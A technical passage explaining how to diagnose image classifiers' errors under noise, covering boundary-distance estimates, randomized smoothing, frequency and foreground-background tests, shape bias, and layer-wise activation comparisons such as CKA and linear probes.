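They also showed that the measure is noisy. Even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in an influential earlier comparison. When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to that comparison, which covered 52 models, the gap between people and machines remained, but many differences between models were not statistically significant. Rankings of networks by how humanlike their errors are therefore deserve little trust without confidence intervals.

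Even without added noise, networks make mistakes that resemble one another's more than people's. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods with three sets of human labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. The networks were more accurate than the people, but their mistakes overlapped mostly with those of other networks. This remained true when the networks learned from different people's labels or had different architectures. The human labels came from online workers, so some of the human mistakes may reflect haste rather than perception.

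Error consistency also ignores which wrong label each observer chose. Caglar and colleagues found that the networks with the most human-like error consistency still had confusion matrices quite unlike people's. An analyst who wants to know whether a network fails for the same reasons people do needs both error consistency and confusion matrices.

### From noise errors to distance

Accuracy and confusion matrices describe what happens at a particular noise level. We can also estimate how close a clean image is to a wrong answer. Suppose, as Fawzi and colleagues did, that the boundary between the correct label and the wrong ones is flat and lies at distance D from the image. Let u be the unit vector, with d components, that points from the image straight towards the boundary.

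Gaussian noise adds σn, where n now stands for all d random draws together. Only the part of the noise along u brings the image closer to the boundary, and its size is

σ(u₁n₁ + u₂n₂ + … + u_d n_d)

A weighted sum of independent normal draws is also normal. Its variance is σ²(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²), which equals σ² because u has length 1. The movement towards the boundary therefore has a standard deviation of σ, however many pixels the image has. The label changes when this movement exceeds D, so

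error rate = Φ(−D/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

D = −σΦ⁻¹(error rate)

If σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the boundary is 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noise vector has length σ√d, which for a 224 × 224 colour image is 0.1 × 388, or 38.8. A typical noisy image is therefore about 167 times as far from the clean image as the nearest error is.

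This accounts for much of what seems mysterious about adversarial perturbations. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.23 alters each number by about 0.15 of one brightness level out of 255, which nobody could see. The classifier could be right on 99% of visibly grainy copies and still have an error that close. Making it more accurate under noise moves the boundary away only slowly, as these values for σ = 0.1 show:

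| Error rate under noise | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.0001% | 0.48 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance.

If the logits change linearly near the image, the distance D is the margin divided by the fastest rate at which the margin can fall per unit of distance. For example, the panda photograph's margin of 1.7 corresponds to a distance of 0.23 if the margin can fall by 7.3 per unit. A network with twice the margin and twice the rate has the same D, so margins are hard to compare between networks unless the analyst also measures this rate.

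Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some with ordinary training and some with noise training. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. The distances were mostly close to the flat-boundary prediction, so the networks' error rates under noise roughly explained how close their adversarial errors were, without assuming an unusually shaped boundary.

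### Where the flat boundary fails

The formula can fail in either direction. A classifier could be right everywhere within a distance of 38.8 from the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond it. With σ = 0.1, it would misclassify about half of all noisy copies, even though the nearest error is 38.8 away. Another classifier could have a thin spike of wrong answers that reaches almost to the clean image. Random noise would hardly ever hit the spike, but an attacker could find it.

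Something like the spike does occur. Ford and colleagues examined a panda photograph that an ImageNet network labelled "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one fairly close to that, at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The noise error rate for one wrong class is a poor guide to the distance to another, and a rare class may never appear in the noisy sample.

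Adversarial training can also curve the boundary. In the same experiments, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed furthest from the prediction, with errors farther away than its noise results implied. A network for handwritten digits was a more extreme case. Adversarial training had made it robust to small perturbations, apparently by teaching it to turn grey pixels black or white, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network.

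With a single flat boundary, the error rate on noisy copies of an image that is classified correctly when clean can never exceed 50%, however large σ becomes. If more than half the copies are wrong, the formula no longer applies at that σ, and the analyst should measure again with weaker noise. Like the earlier theory of random noise, the formula does not cover fog or blur, and clipping makes it less exact for very dark or bright pictures.

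One version of the result holds for a boundary of any shape, but it applies to noisy copies of an image instead of the clean image. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. The errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. So a classifier with a noticeable error rate under noise cannot be secure against small changes to images that are already noisy.

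This suggests that noise training should also protect against attacks, but the evidence is mixed. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built an artificial visual task in which they could approximate unlimited training data. Training with Gaussian noise removed roughly 90% of adversarial errors on this task, and most of the remaining errors were hard cases near the true class boundary. Ford and colleagues found only a moderate benefit on real photographs. The amount of data may explain the difference. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images at σ = 0.15 but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

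### Turning the distance into a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used the same geometry to obtain a guarantee. They replace the classifier with a vote. The new, smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. If the winning label has probability p, and p is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

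R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome of the vote. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58.

The proof uses the worst classifier that could have produced the observed p, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the image a distance r towards that boundary lowers the winning probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. For every other classifier with the same p, the winning probability after the move is at least as high, so the result holds whatever the shape of the real boundary.

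The formula for R is the earlier distance formula with p in place of one minus the error rate, and this similarity makes it easy to overstate the guarantee. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the original classifier, run once on the clean image, may still have an error much closer than R. It also covers only perturbations shorter than R, and a corruption such as fog usually changes an image by far more than 0.58.

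The vote also lowers accuracy. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% accuracy on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, and could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. With σ = 1.0, they could guarantee a radius of 3.0, but only for 12% of images, and accuracy fell to 44%.

### How many images and noise draws

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so it must be estimated from a sample. As *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes, the standard procedure uses 100,000 noise draws per image and replaces p with a lower bound that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure gives no answer. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the bound on p is about 0.99993, so the radius R cannot exceed 3.8σ. A larger radius requires stronger noise or many more draws.

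A diagnosis needs far fewer draws. If the true error rate is q, the chance of seeing no error in n independent draws is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on q of roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 draws without an error, the error rate could still be about 1%, so at σ = 0.1 the boundary could be only 0.23 away. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws without an error.

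Sampling error affects estimates of distance less than estimates of the error rate. Three errors in 300 draws give a 95% interval for the error rate of about 0.2% to 2.9%, a fourteenfold range. The corresponding distances at σ = 0.1 fall only from 0.29 to 0.19.

The precision of the estimated robustness gap depends mostly on the number of different photographs. In the example with 1,000 images, the 95% interval around the gap of 20 points is about ±2.9 points. It would be ±3.9 if the clean and noisy images had come from two separate sets of 1,000 photographs, so using the same photographs for both also makes the estimate more precise. Adding more corrupted copies of the same photographs helps less than adding new photographs. Sui and colleagues used 80,655 corrupted questions made from 849 originals, and an interval that treated them all as independent would be too narrow. Resampling whole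 photographs, each with all its corrupted copies, avoids this mistake.

Each image needs repeated noise draws, however many images are tested. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.1 and found that about 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least one in a thousand at that noise level. A test with one noisy copy per image would miss most of the images with error rates near one in a thousand. Repeated draws also show how much a failure depends on the particular pattern of noise. If an image fails in 280 of 300 draws, the analyst can trace the cause with almost any noisy copy, but if it fails in only three, the pattern is part of the cause and the analyst needs to keep those three copies.

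## Finding which part of the image the failure depends on

Suppose a classifier mislabels a noisy copy of a photograph. The noise altered coarse structure and fine detail, both on the object and around it. To find out which of these changes matters, an analyst makes new images that each disturb only one component and runs them through the classifier. The component can be a band of spatial frequencies, a region such as the background, or a cue such as the object's texture.

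### Adding one frequency at a time

Any image is a sum of waves, which look like stripes that fade smoothly between light and dark. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Low-frequency waves produce gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves produce fine detail, such as fur. In an image 224 pixels wide, the highest horizontal frequency is 112 cycles, at which neighbouring columns alternate between light and dark. Stripes can run in any direction, so each wave's frequency has two parts, u cycles across the image and v cycles down.

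A Fourier heat map shows how sensitive a classifier is to each frequency. Yin and colleagues introduced it in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). For one pair (u, v), the analyst creates the wave

w(i, j) = A cos(2π(ui + vj)/N + φ)

where i and j are a pixel's column and row, N is the width of the image and φ shifts the stripes sideways. The amplitude A is set so that every wave has the same total length ε, measured as for a noise vector. The analyst adds the wave to some test images and subtracts it from the others at random, then records the classifier's error rate. That error rate becomes the colour of one point on the map. Repeating this for other waves fills in the map, with low frequencies at the centre and high ones towards the edges.

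For a 224 × 224 colour image, A is about ε/274, so a wave with ε = 15 changes pixels by at most 14 of the 255 brightness levels. There are about 25,000 distinct waves, and testing them all on 1,000 images would take 25 million runs. Testing every eighth frequency in each direction reduces the total to about 390,000 runs. To study one failed photograph, the analyst can plot its margin for each wave instead of an error rate.

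A heat map shows the effect of waves added one at a time, whereas real noise combines many waves. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 spreads its length of 38.8 evenly over all 25,000 waves, so each gets only about 0.25. The wave in the example above is about 60 times stronger. Networks are not linear, so an analyst cannot add up the points of the map to predict the error rate under a mixture of frequencies. The map is still a reasonable guide to which corruptions to suspect. If errors appear only near its edges, film grain is a more likely cause than fog, which changes gradually across the image.

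### Filtering

The analyst can also remove frequencies from the image. A low-pass filter keeps only frequencies below a cutoff, which blurs the picture. A high-pass filter keeps only those above it, which leaves faint edges and texture. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training on images filtered both ways. They set the cutoff at 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the spectrum and divided the accuracy on filtered images by the accuracy on clean ones, so a network that scores 38% on filtered images and 76% on clean ones has a ratio of 0.5. They then averaged the four ratios.

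Gavrikov and Keuper describe earlier experiments in which networks were highly accurate on high-pass images that look like noise to a person, yet did poorly on low-pass images that people recognise easily. High frequencies therefore contain enough information to identify many objects, and networks can use it. But a network may not rely on this information in an ordinary photograph, where low frequencies are also available. To find out, the analyst has to remove the high frequencies and see whether the prediction fails.

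Even then, the filter may have caused the failure in another way. Most of a photograph's contrast lies at low frequencies, so a high-pass image is faint. It also loses its average brightness, so the analyst has to add a uniform grey to bring the pixel values back into range. A classifier might fail on this image because of the low contrast, whatever frequencies it relies on. A sensible control is to reduce the contrast of the unfiltered photograph by the same amount and check that the classifier still gets it right. An abrupt cutoff also produces ripples beside sharp edges, and a more gradual cutoff reduces them.

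To trace a noise failure, it is often better to filter the noise than the photograph. The analyst splits the saved noise n into a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part, then adds each to the clean image separately. If only the high-frequency part makes the prediction wrong, the failure depends on fine grain. However, the two parts differ in strength. A filter that keeps the lowest 30% of frequencies in each direction keeps only 9% of the energy of Gaussian noise, and 30% of its length. Adding the parts unscaled shows which part of this noise caused the failure. To learn which frequencies the network is more sensitive to, the analyst has to scale both parts to the same length first.

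### The critical-band test

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian and colleagues applied a test from human vision research to neural networks. They converted photographs to grey, reduced their contrast and added Gaussian noise restricted to a narrow band of frequencies, varying the band and the strength of the noise. The critical band is the set of frequencies at which noise pushed accuracy below 50% on a task with 16 broad classes. They summarised it by fitting a bell curve to the results, which gives the band's centre frequency, its width and the peak sensitivity to noise.

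People's critical band for ImageNet photographs is about one octave wide. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as from 16 to 32 cycles per image. Networks had much wider bands, so noise at frequencies that hardly affect people can still make a network fail. If a network misclassifies a grainy photograph that people recognize easily, the analyst can check whether the grain falls inside the network's band but outside the human one.

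The 50% threshold can mislead when networks differ in how well they classify low-contrast images. Suppose one network scores 90% on the grey, low-contrast photographs before any noise is added, and another scores 60%. Noise at some frequency then reduces each network's accuracy by a third, to 60% and 40%. Only the second network falls below the threshold, so only its critical band includes that frequency, although both lost the same proportion of their accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that adversarially trained networks do poorly on low-contrast images, which may partly explain why adversarial training widened the band in the original test. They corrected for this by dividing each network's accuracy under noise by its accuracy before noise. They also used all of ImageNet's validation images and all 1,000 classes to make the measurement more precise.

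### Noise on the object or on the background

Frequency tests treat the whole image alike. To find out where in the picture noise does its damage, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built a dataset called RIVAL10. It contains about 26,000 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, grouped into ten broader ones such as bird, ship and truck. Paid workers traced the outline of each object, and of features such as wings and wheels. An outline gives a mask m, which equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. With the same noise n, the two test images are

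object noise: clip(x + n·m, 0, 1)

background noise: clip(x + n·(1 − m), 0, 1)

The experiments used seven noise strengths, from σ = 0.12 to σ = 0.82, with ten noise draws at each strength for about 5,000 test images. The networks included ordinary and adversarially trained ResNets, vision transformers, and networks trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give related inputs similar internal representations. Each network kept its original weights but had a new final layer trained on the ten classes, and all scored above 90% on clean images.

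Comparing the two accuracies directly would be misleading, because a network that tolerates noise well has little accuracy to lose in either region. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided the difference by the largest difference possible. Relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

where a_bg is accuracy with background noise, a_fg is accuracy with object noise and ā is the average of the two. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object does more harm. If a network scores 80% with background noise and 60% with object noise, ā is 0.7 and RFS is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A second network that scores 98% and 90% has a smaller difference but an RFS of 0.08/0.12, or 0.67, because its average of 94% allows a difference of at most 12 points.

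On average, noise on the object did more harm than noise on the background, but how much more depended heavily on training. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, far below that of ordinary ResNets. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds with weakness to attacks. The strength of the attacks used in training made little difference. Contrastive training also lowered RFS in both ResNets and transformers.

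Transformers' RFS rose as the noise got stronger, while ResNets' stayed about the same. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers shift their attention towards the object when the image is badly corrupted. DeiT transformers had much lower RFS than standard ones, which the researchers think may be due to DeiT's heavy data augmentation. That explanation is uncertain because the standard transformers were also trained on far more photographs.

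The RFS formula works for a single image if the probability of the correct class replaces accuracy. For example, if that probability is 0.2 with background noise and 0.7 with object noise, the image's score is −0.56. RFS also varied between classes. Many photographs of ships and birds had negative scores, which means noise on the sea or the branches did more harm than noise on the ship or the bird. An analyst who relied on an average over all classes would miss this and look for the cause of errors on ships in the wrong part of the image.

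### What saliency maps missed

A saliency map scores each pixel by its apparent influence on a prediction, and many analysts would try one before any noise test. Moayeri and colleagues made saliency maps with Grad-CAM, a popular method, and measured how well the highlighted area overlapped the object. The average overlap was similar across models, although their RFS differed widely. Adversarially trained ResNets had high overlap but the lowest RFS. An analyst with only the maps would have concluded that these networks rely mainly on the object, and would have had no reason to suspect that background noise harmed them so much.

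The maps did help to find individual images worth examining. When the researchers sorted photographs by how little the object stood out from the background in the saliency map, they found ships where the map highlighted the water and birds where it highlighted twigs or a feeder. The classifier had mislabelled some of these images. A saliency map can therefore suggest which region to test by adding noise.

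### How masks mislead

A network can have a low RFS because it uses the background to recognise objects, or because noise on the background creates false evidence for another class, even if the network ignored that background when it was clean. To separate these explanations, the analyst can remove the background's content without adding texture. When Moayeri and colleagues replaced the background with uniform grey, adversarially trained ResNets again lost the most accuracy, along with one type of contrastively trained network. The agreement between the two tests makes it more likely that these networks use backgrounds.

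Grey backgrounds are unlike the training images, and any mask leaves a visible edge. If noise covers exactly the area of a ship, a network could classify the image correctly from the mask's shape even when the noise has destroyed everything inside it. This would make the object seem less important than it is. A grey background also makes the object's outline sharper than in the original photograph. Blurring the edge of the mask helps a little. Using the outline of a different object as a control helps more, because it shows how much of the effect comes from the edge alone.

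The size of the region also matters, because at the same σ a background that covers three-quarters of the image receives three times as much noise energy as the object. Moayeri and colleagues repeated their tests with the total length of the noise held equal and found nearly the same trends, though the differences between classes shrank slightly. In a single image such effects may not average out, so an analyst should test with equal σ and with equal total length.

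For that single image, the saved noise gives four versions to compare. The margins might be:

| Where the noise is | Margin |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.7 |
| Background only | 0.9 |
| Object only | 0.6 |
| Both | −0.8 |

Noise in either region alone does not make the prediction wrong. It lowers the margin by 0.8 in one region and 1.1 in the other, which would leave the margin just below zero if the effects simply added up. Noise in both regions lowers the margin by 2.5, so 0.6 of the drop occurs only when both are noisy. It would be wrong to attribute the error to either region alone, although removing the noise from either one would correct it.

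### Shape against texture

Noise can hide an object's surface pattern but leave its outline readable, and how much this matters depends on which of the two the classifier uses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues tested which one classifiers use by showing them cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* gives the example of a cat with the cracked grey skin of an elephant. People almost always answered "cat", while the four networks in the study tended to answer "elephant".

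The usual summary is the shape bias:

shape bias = S / (S + T)

where S is the number of images the classifier labels by shape and T the number it labels by texture. People average 0.96. Gavrikov and Keuper measured 0.13 and 0.17 for ResNet-50s trained with two modern recipes. A low value supports the conclusion that when shape and texture disagree, the network mostly follows texture. It does not mean that the network cannot recognise shape when the texture is missing or uninformative.

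The ratio also leaves out every image that the classifier labels as neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, one network labels 150 by shape and 450 by texture, and another labels 15 by shape and 45 by texture. Both have a shape bias of 0.25, but the second network gave an unrelated label to 94% of the images. Such labels are common because cue-conflict images are unlike those in an ordinary training set. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), five leading networks labelled 35% of cue-conflict images by shape and 27% by texture when only the object's outline conveyed its shape. That gives a shape bias of 0.56, which excludes the other 38% of images.

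The same study's results for people are hard to compare with those for networks, because the human participants were told which cue to report. They were right on 87% of trials for shape and 56% for texture. Putting these numbers into the formula would give 0.61, close to the networks' 0.56, but it would measure how well people can read each cue, not which one they prefer. It is safer to conclude that people read shape better than the networks did, since their 87% exceeds the networks' shape and texture answers combined.

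Researchers still disagree about whether convolutional networks can learn to use shape. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, attributes some of this disagreement to differences in method, and argues that texture bias comes from the architecture and will persist whatever the training data. Training can raise the measured shape bias, and Gavrikov and Keuper cite an augmentation method that did so without making the network more robust to corruptions. A higher measured shape bias does not settle the argument, because a network could score well on cue-conflict images by recognising short pieces of contour, such as a pointed ear, without using the overall shape.

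### Testing overall shape

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested overall shape more directly in a study published in *iScience* in September 2026. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some images were solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. In a third kind, many small copies of an object filled the picture, which kept the object's details but removed its usual outline.

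No network fully reproduced the human pattern across all conditions. When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people. This design avoids a weakness of cue-conflict images, because a silhouette contains no competing texture that could count as a second right answer. The result also fits the models' advantage over people on the heavily covered images of LAION-C. A classifier that relies on local detail can identify an object from small visible patches, but it has almost no such detail to use in a silhouette.

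Silhouettes are rare in photograph collections, though, so a network may fail on them because it saw few in training. The study tested a range of networks, so a quirk of one architecture or training recipe is unlikely to explain the result, but most of them could still have been trained on too few silhouettes. Südostschweiz attributes the failures to a fundamental difference in how networks work, but a comparison of accuracies can't support a claim that strong.

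Retraining only the final layer can help show whether a network misclassifies altered images because they are unfamiliar or because its earlier layers have lost the necessary information. Moayeri and colleagues did this using photographs with grey backgrounds. Transformers then classified these images accurately, but the other networks did not. The transformers' earlier layers had evidently kept enough information about the object for the final layer to use. In the other networks, removing the background had damaged the features, so retraining the final layer was not enough. An analyst can run the same check on silhouettes, filtered images or cue-conflict images before concluding that a network cannot use what they contain.

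## Finding the layer where the noisy image departs from the clean one

Retraining the final layer shows how much usable information reaches it. To find where in the network the noise caused the error, an analyst compares the activations for the clean and noisy images at every layer. Because the images differ in their pixels, their activations usually differ from the first layer on, and there is rarely a single layer where they suddenly diverge. The analyst looks for the layer where the difference becomes large enough, or of the right kind, to change the answer.

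### Recording both runs

The analyst runs the clean image and its saved noisy copy through the same network and records each layer's output, usually with a forward hook, a small function that copies the output without altering the computation. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025), a method for visualising how a layer groups its inputs, attaches hooks after a layer's nonlinear function rather than before it. This suits a noise analysis too, because later layers receive only that output. If noise raises a unit's weighted sum from −5 to −1 and the function replaces negative values with zero, the unit outputs zero for both images and the change does not reach later layers. In a ResNet, where a shortcut adds each block's input to its output, the hook should come after the addition so that it also records what the shortcut carries.

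Some layers behave randomly during training or rescale each image using the others in its batch. The analyst has to switch off both behaviors, and can check this by running the clean image twice, which should give zero deviation at every layer.

Storage limits how many activations can be saved. The first layer of a ResNet-50 produces 64 feature maps of 112 × 112 activations, or 802,816 numbers per image. Averaging each feature map to one number saves space but can hide the noise, because random increases at some positions cancel decreases at others.

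The most useful control is a second copy of the image that has equally strong noise but that the network still classifies correctly. If a layer's activations deviate from those for the clean image just as much for this copy as for the misclassified one, the size of the deviation does not explain the error.

### Measuring the change in one image

Let h be a layer's activations for the clean image and ĥ its activations for the noisy one. Two simple measures are

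relative deviation = ‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖

cosine similarity = (ĥ · h) / (‖ĥ‖ ‖h‖)

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The first measure does not distinguish between directions of change, and the second does not register changes in length. If noise halves every activation, the relative deviation is 0.5 but the cosine similarity is still 1. Athreya and Rosen prefer cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) because a learned representation mostly encodes meaning in its direction, and because ordinary distances between points become hard to tell apart in high dimensions. A change in length can still matter, though. Halving the last layer's activations halves the margin, which leaves less room for further noise.

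Cosine similarity also needs a reference point, such as the similarity between unrelated photographs in the same layer. Where activations cannot be negative, two unrelated photographs may have a similarity of 0.9. A noisy copy that scores 0.92 against the clean image then differs from it almost as much as an unrelated photograph would. In a layer where unrelated photographs score 0.1, a score of 0.92 would indicate a small change.

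### Comparing sets of images

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), compares a layer's response to many images at once. Let X be a table with one row per clean image and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's average, and let Y be the same table for the noisy copies. Then

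CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

XXᵀ lists how similar each pair of images is in that layer. The brackets multiply two such lists entry by entry and add the products, and ‖XXᵀ‖ is the square root of that sum when both lists are XXᵀ. CKA is high when the similarities among the noisy images follow the same pattern as those among the clean ones.

*POUR* (2025), a paper on removing learned information from networks, proves that CKA stays at 1 if all the activations are rotated or multiplied by the same constant. This helps when comparing two separately trained networks, whose units have no common order, but it is a drawback within one network, because the later layers have fixed weights. If noise reversed the sign of every centred activation, CKA would be 1 even though the next layer would receive the opposite evidence. CKA also does not detect any shift that the noise causes equally in all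 images, because it subtracts each unit's average activation.

CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes how moving a single image's activations can bring CKA almost to zero without making the classes harder to separate. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that CKA can change even if all the distances between images stay in the same order.

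The number of images also affects CKA. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated data when units greatly outnumber images. For random activations from p units and n images, it is roughly p/(p + n). With 500 images, that gives 0.999 for the 802,816 activations in the first layer of a ResNet-50 and 0.80 for the 2,048 in its last hidden layer. Real activations are correlated, which weakens the effect, but an early layer can still look more stable than a late one only because it has more units. A corrected version of CKA avoids this. Analysts should also say which variant of CKA they used, because *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that variants give different results on the same data.

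Athreya and Rosen instead examine whether a layer keeps images of the same class together. They take 200 photographs from CIFAR-10, 20 from each of its ten classes, and link any two whose cosine distance is below a threshold. Images linked directly or through others form a cluster. In a vision transformer with layers numbered 0 to 11, clean images of the same class clustered together only in the last two layers. On average, the largest cluster of a class contained 23% of its clean images at layer 9, 77% at layer 10 and 87% at layer 11.

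Corruption broke these clusters up. The table shows layer 11 at the highest severity.

| Corruption | Accuracy | Clusters | Share of a class in its largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 33 | 0.87 |
| Motion blur | 81.8% | 94 | 0.52 |
| JPEG compression | 80.0% | 89 | 0.56 |
| Fog | 75.8% | 94 | 0.53 |
| Gaussian noise | 68.3% | 128 | 0.37 |

The increase is too large to be sampling variation, since ten different sets of clean photographs gave between 18 and 52 clusters. However, fragmentation is only a rough guide to accuracy, because a class can split into several clusters that all stay on the correct side of the decision boundary. Fog and motion blur produced the same number of clusters but differed by six points in accuracy.

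Athreya and Rosen conclude that the classes split into many small clusters without mixing, because 95% of images under the strongest Gaussian noise still belonged to the majority class of their cluster, compared with 96% of clean images. But an image alone in its cluster always counts as a match, and with 128 clusters for 200 images, many are alone or nearly alone. About 5% of all the noisy images are mismatched, but the share is about 14% when one image per cluster is set aside, so some mixing probably occurred. In another of their experiments, with black and white specks on 10% of pixels, the classes merged into a few large clusters and accuracy fell to 62.0%.

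Other encoders may respond in other ways. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) cites work by Bao and colleagues in which corruption reduced the spread both within and between classes in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. The corruption results in *HOLE* come from the last layer alone, so they show the final damage but not where it began.

### Signal-to-noise ratio and linear probes

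If the object's outline is known, an analyst can compare a layer's activations on the object with those around it. Fiorentinos, in *Signal to Noise Dynamics and Feature Robustness in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at Rhodes University, did this for brain MRI scans with outlined tumours. For each feature map, the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is

SNR = 10 log₁₀(mean activation in the tumour / standard deviation in the background)

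The value for a layer is an average over images. A mean activation of 2.0 inside the tumour and a standard deviation of 0.5 outside it give a ratio of 6 decibels. If the layer subtracted 1.5 from every activation, the ratio would drop to 0 decibels, although the tumour would stand out from its surroundings just as much. The measure also counts all variation outside the tumour as noise, even where healthy tissue helps with the diagnosis.

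A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts the class from a weighted sum of one layer's activations, so its accuracy is closely related to the classifier's own task. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea and found that classes become steadily easier to separate linearly as depth increases. Low probe accuracy in an early layer is therefore normal, and the effect of noise is better measured by the difference between clean and noisy accuracy at the same layer.

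The meaning of a probe's accuracy depends on which images it learns from. A probe trained on clean activations and tested on noisy ones shows whether the evidence for each class still lies in the same directions. A probe trained and tested on noisy activations shows whether any linear evidence remains. If only the second probe succeeds, the noise has moved the information without destroying it, and later layers may be unable to use it because their weights are fixed. Both probes need test photographs that weren't used in training, since a probe with thousands of inputs can fit a small training set by chance. Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information.

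Fiorentinos compared signal-to-noise ratio and probe accuracy in nine convolutional networks. On the original scans, the ratio in a ResNet-50 peaked early and then declined, while probe accuracy rose. Under strong Gaussian noise (σ = 1.0), the ratio fell sharply through the layers of VGG-16, an older network without shortcuts, but the probes in its last layers were still almost perfectly accurate. In DenseNet-121, which passes each layer's output to many later layers, probe accuracy stayed low throughout. These results support Fiorentinos's conclusion that the ratio alone does not reliably predict accuracy.

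The thesis also attributes DenseNet-121's weakness to its connections spreading the noise. This is plausible but untested, because the networks differ in many other ways and the experiment did not remove or change any connections. The results come from one dataset and one type of added noise.

### Stable and unstable units

The measures so far describe a whole layer. *Suppress and Diversify*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, scores individual units. If z is a unit's response to a clean image x, and ẑ its response to the corrupted image x̂, the score is

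change ratio = ‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖x − x̂‖

with both lengths normalised. Units whose ratio is below the study's threshold γ count as stable. In a trained ResNet-18, the share of stable units fell from the first stage of the network to the fifth and again to the ninth. This happened under Gaussian noise and fog, and the other 13 corruptions showed a similar pattern.

The study then tested whether stable units matter for robustness. It ranked the units of the first stage by their average change ratio, kept either the more stable or the less stable half, and set the other half to zero. Because this disrupts the rest of the network, the study trained new linear classifiers on clean images, one after each of several later stages and one at the end. Networks with the more stable half had a smaller robustness gap than those with the less stable half at every point measured, for all 15 corruptions.

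This intervention is better evidence than the ranking alone. However, it measures the gap between clean and noisy accuracy, and a half that carried less information could have a smaller gap because its clean accuracy was lower to begin with. For example, a unit that gave the same response to every photograph would be perfectly stable but useless for classification.

The training method built on this finding replaces the less stable filters early in training. At intervals, it compares the first stage's responses to clean images with its responses to copies with altered contrast and added noise, usually using CKA, and stores the most stable version of the filters. The score used to choose this version also includes a bonus for later versions, on the assumption that filters become better at telling classes apart as training continues. The method then keeps the most stable half of the stored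 filters and replaces the other half with altered copies of the first, made by shuffling their channels and flipping or transposing their weights. These filters stay fixed while the rest of the network continues to train.

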